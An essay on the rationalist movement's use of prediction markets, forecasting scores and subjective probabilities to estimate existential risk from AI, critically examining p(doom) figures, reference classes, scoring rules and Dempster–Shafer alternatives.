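# Rationalism, prediction markets and existential risk: the claims and where the reasoning is strained

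## The rationalist argument for forecasting catastrophe

The rationalist community is a loose movement of writers, programmers, researchers and donors who hold that people should state their beliefs as explicit probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. It developed from the late 2000s onward around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members write about everything from diet to statistics, but they return most often to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They debate nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and above all advanced AI, and they attach probabilities to these risks. For example, a rationalist might put the chance of a nuclear war this century at 5%, rather than just call it unlikely, and offer to bet on it.

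### How the movement met its subject

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky did much of the early writing. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had spent years proposing betting markets as a way to settle factual disputes. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had co-founded a small institute in 2000 to work on machines smarter than people. From late 2006 they shared the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding texts of LessWrong, a site where anyone could post and vote. According to a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI safety research, some of LessWrong's first members came from SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, who want technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. So the interest in catastrophe came first, at least for Yudkowsky, who wanted better reasoners so that people could think clearly about AI.

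Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose Oxford institute sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early years, supplied the concept of existential risk. He defined it in a 2002 paper and explained that ordinary prudence fails against it because people learn to manage most dangers by trial and error, which is impossible with extinction. Yudkowsky added a psychological reason in a 2008 chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited. People judge how likely a disaster is partly by how easily they can recall one, and no one has a memory of human extinction. Anyone who accepts both points needs a forecasting method that relies on neither past cases nor untrained intuition. Explicit probabilities, and bets on them, looked like a candidate.

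Funding came in the 2010s, mostly from effective altruism, a related movement whose members try to find where a donation does the most good. Many of them rank causes by multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value, so they need a probability of catastrophe to compare preventing it with other causes. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to this practice, effective altruists have directed hundreds of millions of dollars toward reducing existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, used subjective probabilities to weigh that work against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare.

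The movement also gained platforms for forecasting. In 2015 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who had helped found an existential-risk charity the year before, co-founded Metaculus. Its users state probabilities on public questions and are scored once the answers are known, without any trading. Manifold, which opened around the start of 2022, is a prediction market where anyone can write a question and users trade contracts, mostly with play money, that pay out if a stated event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi, where real-money trading grew sharply between 2024 and 2026, have a much wider public, but the essayist Rufus Knuppel, in *p(doom)*, credits the rationalists with preparing the way for them.

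### Hanson's idea futures

The betting half of the programme predates the blogs. In the late 1980s Hanson belonged to a circle around Xanadu, a project to build a hypertext publishing system before the World Wide Web existed. Its members hoped that making every criticism of a text easy to find would improve how academics, and society generally, develop ideas. According to Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts festival, Hanson began to doubt in 1988 how well they had thought this through, and he soon came up with betting markets instead. Others had already proposed similar schemes. When the Cato Institute asked him how one becomes an expert in prediction markets, Hanson answered that he "just first wrote about it a lot before other people."

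Hanson (1990) made the argument at length in a conference paper, *Could Gambling Save Science*. He complained that universities reward researchers for telling a good story rather than for being right, that referees judge other people's proposals at no risk to themselves, and that reporters seek out the scientists most prone to hyperbole. Once a question touches policy, as the greenhouse effect did at the time, he thought each camp accuses the other of self-interest and the public loses sight of what the experts think. Hanson wanted markets on disputed scientific questions that anyone could enter. Newspapers would print the odds, and journalists and officials would treat them as the current consensus. He called them "idea futures" because traders would bet on what a panel of judges will conclude when the evidence is in, much as traders in corn futures bet on what corn will cost in nine months.

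Hanson expected this consensus to be honest because distorting it would cost money. In one of his invented examples, a food company wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. Its usual tactic is to fund rival studies until the public gives up. If there is a betting market, the company must either keep buying bets it knows are bad, with no obvious limit on the expense, or persuade professional speculators, who know which laboratories find whatever their funders want. Employees who know about the bluff can also bet against the company. The company eventually gives in and starts research on safer peanut butter.

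Hanson also wrote that people who dispute the market odds should "put up or shut up" and back their claims with at least a token bet. He gave the example of Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist whose theory of continental drift geologists dismissed as impossible for decades. With a market, Wegener could have offered odds of 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would then have had to accept that figure or bet enough to lower it, and silence or ridicule would no longer have been enough. Hanson exempted ideas that someone offers merely as interesting, and demanded bets only from people who insist that something is true and ask why others won't agree.

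Early warning is the part of the argument that bears most directly on catastrophe. In a short article for *Foresight Update No 10* (1990), the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, Hanson imagined officials who were in danger of ignoring the nanoassembler, a hypothetical microscopic machine that could copy itself from simple chemicals. The officials know little about technology and do not know which experts to trust. They see a market with odds of 20% for such a device by 2005, decide that the matter is serious, and pay for a market of their own. The new market has an exact claim, about a device smaller than a cubic millimetre that can run ordinary computer programs and replicate in under a year, and judges who will rule on it in 2010. The officials then use its odds when they make policy.

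Hanson invented all of this to illustrate the mechanism, but he also had some real evidence of a different kind. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of weather, was placing about 25 bets a month against the bookmaker William Hill and had won 80% of them over six months, while the official weather service refused to take him seriously. Hanson thought the bookmaker's adjusted odds should guide British agricultural policy. The argument is fair for weather, because Corbyn's bets settled quickly and in large numbers, so he, the bookmaker and onlookers could learn from the results, whereas a claim about whether a nanoassembler would exist by 2005 settles only once.

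Small trials followed. Hanson helped to design a market inside the Xanadu company in 1990, the web-based Foresight Exchange from 1994, and later projects for the American defence and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA, according to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*. By June 1996 more than 1,500 people were betting play money on over 200 questions on the Foresight Exchange. Hanson wrote that month on his web page *Idea Futures* that its odds were "often too optimistic" and that he expected real money to do much better. In 2000 members of the Foresight Institute added claims to their own market about how and when AI would appear. Markets on scientific questions, the use Hanson had first proposed, took longer. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) recounts how a conversation in a bar about Hanson's 1990 paper led the economist Anna Dreber and her colleagues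 to set up a market on which psychology studies would fail to replicate.

### Prices, calibration and scores

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a nuclear weapon explodes in a war before 2035, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 12 cents, the market's implied probability is 12%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 20% values each contract at 20 cents, so she expects to gain 8 cents on average on each one she buys at 12. She takes the cheapest offers first, so the price rises as she buys. She stops when it reaches 20 cents or when she has risked as much as she wants to. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% expects to gain by selling, and sells to her. The price settles when neither side wants to trade further, and it moves again when somebody learns something new.

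In Hanson's scheme, a bank creates the contracts and sells them in pairs for $1. One contract pays $1 if the event happens and the other pays $1 if it does not. The bank takes no risk because it will pay out on exactly one of them. The pairing also keeps prices consistent. If "yes" sells at 12 cents and "no" at 85, anyone can buy both for 97 cents, redeem them for $1 and keep the difference. On Polymarket, the "yes" and "no" prices also add up to $1. In early 2026, Knuppel found a contract there on whether the United States would acquire part of Greenland that year, with "yes" at 27 cents and "no" at 73.

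Few people trade on obscure questions, so Hanson proposed an automatic trader that always quotes a price. His magazine essay on the scheme, *Idea Futures*, includes a tabletop version. Red chips pay $10 if a player wins a hand of poker, and a pencil on a numbered scale marks the price. When the pencil lies between 5 and 6, anyone may buy a red chip for $6 or sell one for $5. Each purchase moves the pencil up a notch, so the next buyer pays $7, and each sale moves it down. A sponsor who funds a computer program to do this on a serious question will probably lose a little money, as payment for information, to the people who move the price toward the right answer.

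Reading a market price as a probability builds on a definition in the tradition of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in which a person's degree of belief in an event is the price she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if it happens. Hanson extended that definition from one person to a society. Prices can still differ from beliefs, because people who dislike risk bet less than their beliefs would justify, and people who already stand to lose from an event may buy the contract as insurance at a price above the event's probability. Hanson thought such distortions minor as long as the stakes are small relative to traders' wealth and cautious traders do not all favor the same side.

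Forecasters use calibration to test whether the prices, or the people behind them, deserve trust. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives 10% happen about one time in ten, and those she gives 70% about seven times in ten. The Cosmos Institute stresses that calibration is a property of her whole record, not of any single forecast. Checking it for small probabilities takes a very long record. If she gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated events whose true chance is 3%, there is still about one chance in five that no more than one of them happens. Her record would then look fine even though she had understated every risk threefold.

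Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Tournament organisers therefore use scores that also reward forecasters for making that distinction. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the event does not happen and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

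A forecaster gets her best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 20% and says so, she expects an average score of 0.16. Answering 50% would worsen that to 0.25, and answering 0% would worsen it to 0.20. Statisticians call any formula with this feature a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is another. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer zero are better. Her 20% forecast scores −0.22 if the event doesn't occur and −1.61 if it does. If she had said 0% and the event occurred, her score would be minus infinity, and no later forecast could bring her average back up.

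The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters a lot for rare disasters. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the Brier score separates that forecaster from one who says 1% by only 0.00008 per question on average. The logarithmic score separates them by about 0.014, which is still small but far larger relative to ordinary differences between forecasters. Neither score can be calculated until the question resolves.

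### The argument in six premises

Rationalists seldom write out the whole case for forecasting catastrophe in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. People can and should state their beliefs about unprecedented events as probabilities.
2. Structured argument, such as breaking a scenario into steps and answering objections to each, improves those probabilities.
3. Markets and forecasting tournaments combine many people's probabilities and discipline them, because careless forecasters lose money or points.
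4. This holds for catastrophe and extinction as well as for elections and weather.
5. Conditional forecasts, which compare the probability of disaster if a government adopts a policy with the probability if it does not, show which policies reduce the risk.
6. The resulting numbers should guide what governments, companies and donors do.

The order of the premises matters because a person can accept the early ones and reject any later one. Someone might think that markets forecast elections very well and still doubt that they can provide any information about extinction. Many rationalists, including some of the founders, reject at least one of the premises.

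Few rationalists object to stating a probability for an unprecedented event, but they disagree about how far to rely on the number. "P(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, began as an inside joke among rationalists, and many who use it know that it is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. Some defend such figures as rough heuristics. The Cosmos Institute replies that people who say this must then keep the figures out of calculations of expected value. This reply has force against anyone who calls a figure a loose guess and then uses it to set a budget.

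A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann implies that two ideally rational people who start from the same prior beliefs, and who each know the other's current opinion, cannot go on disagreeing. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who knew the theorem well, debated at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008 whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else, and neither persuaded the other. They were still arguing in January 2010, when Peter (2010) reported in *Foresight 2010* that they dominated a lunch table at a conference with a dispute over whether new intelligences would have many different goals or a single system of goals. Hanson later proposed a three-year study of the first possibility, a world of many competing AIs, in a document that Open Philanthropy put on its website. Real people do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the stalemate does not disprove it, but it does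 suggest that careful argument between able people can leave a question about AI almost as open as before. Outsiders have long accused the movement of preferring reasoning to evidence, a charge that Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex rejects.

The community's own claims about prediction markets are more moderate than its reputation suggests. The LessWrong Wiki's *Prediction market* claims only that they are at least as accurate as other institutions that forecast the same events with similar participants. The role of money is also still disputed. Hanson wrote in 1990 that a game without money "makes the incentives suspect", while Metaculus and Manifold have built large followings using points and play money.

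Hanson himself raised a doubt about extending the method to extinction. In 1990 he wrote that few people would bet on nuclear war destroying most of civilization, even though many would like the insurance, because they could not trust the bank to be there when they won. Similarly, he thought hardly anyone would bet that technology will soon make everybody too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. In both cases a trader can be right and gain nothing, so the price may not reflect what people believe. Hanson hoped to get around some of this problem by linking distant questions to nearer ones that research could settle.

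The movement also disagrees about conditional forecasts. Hanson has argued since at least 2000 for "futarchy" (listed among his *Idea Futures Publications*), a form of government that would use markets to judge which policies work. Other writers on LessWrong object that market prices can forecast disaster after a policy even if the policy wouldn't cause it, for instance because governments tend to adopt it only when things are already going badly.

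The unease about basing policy on these numbers goes back to Yudkowsky, who in 2007 described "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to harm an astronomical number of people. However small the probability that the threat is real, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look like the better bet. Extinction risk poses a milder form of the problem. A project that cuts the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average if a donor counts only the eight billion people now alive, and vastly more if future generations count too. The donor may therefore choose the project over every well-tested charity because of a guess nobody can check. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, has cautioned against taking such estimates at face value.

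## Can an unprecedented event have a usable probability?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discusses the post alongside an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. People can state a probability for something that has never happened, but the number is usable only if someone who must choose between options should expect to choose better with it than without it.

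### Probability as a degree of belief

For a frequentist, a probability describes a process that can repeat. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, and anyone can check this by drawing many times. Nobody can rerun the century to count how often humanity dies out, so on this view extinction has no numerical probability. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an explainer for rationalist readers, opens with a common quarrel in which one person gives an event a 20% chance and another says she made the number up.

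Bayesians reply that a probability is a degree of belief, which shows in the bets and choices a person would accept. The prices she would pay for de Finetti's $1 tickets on an event and its opposite must add up to $1. If she would pay 12 cents for a ticket on a nuclear war before 2035 and 95 cents for one on no such war, anyone who sells her both gains 7 cents whatever happens. But this rule doesn't determine how likely she should think war is. Someone who gives nuclear war 12% and someone who gives it 0.001% both avoid a guaranteed loss, as long as each gives the remainder to no war.

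Scott Alexander makes a more practical case in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who conclude that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. Reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics, so the team needs finer grades of "unlikely". Percentages supply a hundred of them. Alexander adds that people who use percentages are often well calibrated, and that even the last digit of a superforecaster's 23% carries information. (Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions.)

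Many people feel that a precise number claims more knowledge than the forecaster has. Alexander replies that a probability expresses the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. He compares three cases: a fair coin, a coin that you suspect is biased without knowing which way, and an unfamiliar process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. You should give heads a 50% chance in all three, even though you know far more about the fair coin than about the unfamiliar process. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a forecast can ask the forecaster separately.

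Alexander goes so far as to say that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. A well-known problem with this rule is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. The same person could ask whether AI will destroy humanity, cripple it, or leave it unharmed. If she gives each of these 50%, the total is 150%, and if she gives each a third, she contradicts her first answer. Alexander would say that nobody is really this ignorant, because people know that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a trivial invention, and they can weigh these two facts.

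Alexander's most persuasive example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose they give a 17% chance that Joe Biden will face impeachment. Events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time, they adjust the figure sensibly when there is news, and an oil trader who relied on such figures would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander sees no point in denying that 17% is the chance of impeachment. If critics insist on another word, he would call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. I find no fault with this for politics, where forecasters can be checked on many similar questions.

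Alexander then asks readers to treat a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100 in the same way. He concedes only that people should consider such figures more tentative. But the 17% is credible because of a long record on similar questions, which the 20% lacks.

People already use probabilities for unrepeatable events in ordinary life. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet gives the example of a company, which cannot go bankrupt often enough to give a frequency. Investors guess at the risk anyway, their guesses affect the share price, and other people act on that price. This example is a good answer to someone who rejects every subjective probability. It helps less with extinction, because thousands of other companies have gone bankrupt and investors who misjudge the risk lose money.

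People who refuse to state a probability still tend to have one. Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, makes this point in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Someone who calls a risk negligible, or warns that a policy would increase it, has compared likelihoods without giving figures.

Figures also allow people to check one belief against another. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, though Hickman didn't intend them to be. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's total. The sceptic has to change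 at least one of her figures, and nobody would have noticed the problem if she had said only "negligible" and "more worried". Still, consistency is a low bar, because wildly different sets of figures can meet it.

### Past cases and models

The best-known critics of these numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object that the figures for AI extinction have no adequate basis. In the preface to an October 2026 reissue, they add that quantified forecasts are generally good and that Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress.

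In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, deduce the probability from a model they both trust, or ask the sceptic to rely on her judgement because it has been good before.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. No class is uniquely correct, since the insurer could group drivers by city, age or car, but Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, but he thinks forecasters can still learn from such classes.

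Even a sparse record can give a rough probability of nuclear war. No state used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years from 1946 to 2025. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without, gives a 1 in 82 chance, or 1.2%, of an attack in the following year. A common alternative adds half a year of each and gives 0.6%. These estimates are crude because leaders, arsenals and alliances have changed, but two reasonable people who start from this record will at least begin within a factor of two of each other. Hickman cites the nuclear analyst James Acton, who compares the task to forecasting the 2024 American presidential election using only the results from before 1804, but still thinks it is worth trying.

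Human extinction has no such record. It has never happened, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because only members of a surviving species could notice it. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, or whether people would lose control of it. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the blog where their essay first appeared, suggested encounters between unequal societies, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. Disaster looks very unlikely if AI is grouped with new technologies in general, as in Alexander's starting point, but is the normal result if AI is grouped with such encounters. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the choice of class, which the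 forecaster makes by intuition.

Hickman thinks forecasters can manage without an agreed reference class. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. But one good forecast proves little, and the Metaculus users had a steady supply of relevant news, while forecasters of extinction have much less to update on.

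A good model can make up for the lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide, and they take the frequency of impacts at that energy as the risk.

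The pseudonymous blogger titotal tries the same thing with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls follow a power law: each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the line bends very slightly downwards, the answer falls by a factor of a thousand or more. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and a difference of that size, extended across seven orders of magnitude, changes the answer by a factor of more than ten billion.

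The asteroid estimate avoids this because the physics of impacts stays the same from century to century, whereas weapons and societies change. But it covers only part of the risk because, as titotal points out, people might deflect an incoming asteroid, and there is no reliable way to estimate whether they would succeed. The risk from AI is even harder to estimate. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than anything in the asteroid model. Even a correct answer would leave open whether people could control the system.

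Models can also be wrong, and for small risks that possibility can matter more than anything in the model. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million. The analyst thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the model is badly mistaken, in which case she would guess the risk is 1%. Her overall estimate is then about eleven in a million, ten of which come from the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom, who says forecasters must include this uncertainty. They infer that any forecaster who follows his advice is guessing, since no model can supply the probability of its own failure. They are right, but this problem affects every model to some extent, and people have tested some models far more thoroughly than others.

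### Why the estimates differ so much

Without a reference class or a model, forecasters have to use their judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the more worried AI experts gave probabilities at least a hundred times higher than those of the less worried superforecasters. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". Yet Véliz also says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. If she is entitled to that opinion, some of the numbers are better than others, though the spread proves that many of them are badly wrong.

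Some of the spread comes from the question itself. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is between ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong her guess can be. titotal notes that the probability of extinction has no such natural limits. A forecaster can be wrong by a factor of a million without any sign of the error.

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal cites a survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first told people from the same sample about some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million,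 which is 750,000 times lower. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. People rarely use percentages below 1% in daily life, so asking for a percentage may push answers up, while the lightning example may push them down. At least one of the medians must be wrong by orders of magnitude. However, the participants were members of the public, and experienced forecasters may be less easily swayed.

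Modesty can also produce bad estimates. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Ed wrongly treats his ignorance as a reason for a middling number. Alexander's advice to start at 50% when totally ignorant would encourage the same mistake in anyone who adjusted too timidly.

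A very small probability can be reasonable even without statistics. titotal discusses a claim that it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will deliberately steer an asteroid into the Earth this century. Very few people want to kill billions, a deflection mission would need dozens or hundreds of them to cooperate, and hitting a planet is much harder than missing it. These are good reasons for a tiny probability, though they don't give an exact figure.

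Groups can then turn one person's guess into a consensus. titotal describes a prominent thinker who puts a new risk at 5% in a report. Others defer to the figure or anchor on it, and 5% soon becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had written 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and that a high p(doom) can signal commitment in AI safety circles. Other biases lower estimates. titotal mentions that people tend to assume the future will resemble the present and to avoid distressing information. Nobody has measured which effects are larger, so simply lowering the published numbers is not a safe way to correct them.

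Most people who hear such a number know little of this. Valentine (2026), writing from within the rationalist community, concedes this point to the critics in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*. When an AI researcher says 20%, other rationalists hear something like "unlikely but far from impossible". The public assumes that the expert used a well-understood procedure, as weather forecasters and surgeons do. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that her portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed, which would anger the client even if the guess was sincere.

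### Can scores expose an exaggerated risk?

A forecaster who can't explain her estimate may still ask people to trust it because of her record. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has better scores on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate, because exaggerating small risks barely affects a forecaster's scores.

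They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever it is lower than that, even if it is one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor find that each must make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average logarithmic score. With the Brier score, the number is on the order of a trillion.

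G's minimum is ε, here 0.01. F and G differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true chance is below that minimum. On those events, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is of order ε² and ε³. Luck makes scores vary from question to question, and its effect on an average of N scores shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Reducing that effect below F's advantage takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score and about 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

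This calculation leaves out the constants and assumes that F and G forecast different events. The figures below are a recalculation, not taken from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, that includes the constants and also covers the case where both answer the same questions. The number of forecasts needed is about 2.7 times the variance of the difference between F's score and G's, divided by the square of F's average advantage. Under the logarithmic score, that advantage is ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. When F and G answer different questions, the variance is 0.5, so each needs about 2 billion forecasts, even more than Narayanan and Kapoor estimate.

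Far fewer questions are needed to tell F and G apart when both answer the same ones, as entrants in a tournament often do. They give identical answers to 99 questions in 100, so luck on those questions affects both equally and cancels out. The variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about ε²/4, and 100,000 questions are enough. If every question also concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, F's average advantage and the variance both become about ε/4, and roughly 1,000 questions are enough.

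| What F and G forecast | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, true chances from 0 to 100% | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same events, true chances from 0 to 100% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| The same events, true chances from 0 to 1% | 1,000 | 800 |

The last row makes intuitive sense because, out of 1,000 events with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about five will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. The figures are approximate, especially where so few events occur, and they assume that the events are independent. Larger exaggerations take fewer forecasts to detect. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. There would be only a 5% chance of seeing none if her 1% were right.

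So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". Organisers could ask many forecasters about dam failures, coups, bank collapses and reactor accidents in particular places and months, then check whether their small probabilities were too high. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock, does something related. According to Harford, it uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of humanity. If the smaller disasters happen, people will be able to observe them and may learn something about the larger ones.

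Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that scoring rewards exaggeration. They think an unsure forecaster does best to report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score has an unlimited penalty for a mistaken 0%, but she actually does best to report the mean. If she considers 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% equally likely to be the right figure, the mean is 3.4%, well above the middle value of 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a note, and suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people usually mean by a belief. But a forecaster who has to bet should use 3.4%, because that is her chance of the event after allowing for her own uncertainty.

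A good record on rare events might still not carry over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is superb at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her. A forecaster who does well on dam failures has shown that she doesn't habitually estimate a 1 in 10,000 risk at 1%, but she may know nothing about whether people could control a superintelligent AI. Hickman would look at more closely related questions and give less weight to people who have been repeatedly surprised by AI progress. That seems sensible, although someone can accurately predict how fast AI will improve and still be quite wrong about what it will do to humanity.

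### Belief and Plausibility

If the evidence is this thin, a single probability may be the wrong way to express it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes an alternative that draws on Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that separates randomness from ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the others. Only one face certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6 in rolling one, which Lohn calls the Belief. Every face except the two blanks could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you have to give a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the faces you haven't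 seen. If you saw them all, the three numbers would be the same.

Lohn splits an expert's opinion about a catastrophe into certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might be claiming to understand the risk completely, with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or she might be claiming to know almost nothing, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The formula still gives 25%, but Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

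Some disagreements might therefore be about how much people think they know rather than about the danger. In an earlier study that Lohn uses, sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics would then have a lot of evidence against catastrophe (N = 0.4995) and the worried group hardly any (N = 0.0015). This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the two groups how much they thought they knew.

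The second expert's 25% depends on Lohn's formula, which divides her ignorance between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same ratio as her evidence. If she divides it equally instead, her probability is 49.9%. The same change raises the die's 1/3 to 5/12. So an expert who is almost entirely ignorant can get very different probabilities from the same evidence, depending on how she divides her ignorance, and the evidence doesn't tell her how to do that. This supports Lohn's complaint about single numbers, but it is also a weakness in his own way of calculating them.

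Combining experts' opinions raises similar difficulties. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If an analyst treats the rest of each opinion as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds some evidence of danger and neither offers any against it. If the analyst treats the rest as certainty that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2%. Yager's rule instead counts the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that these methods can produce paradoxes, and that people may be no better at estimating Belief and Plausibility than at estimating probability.

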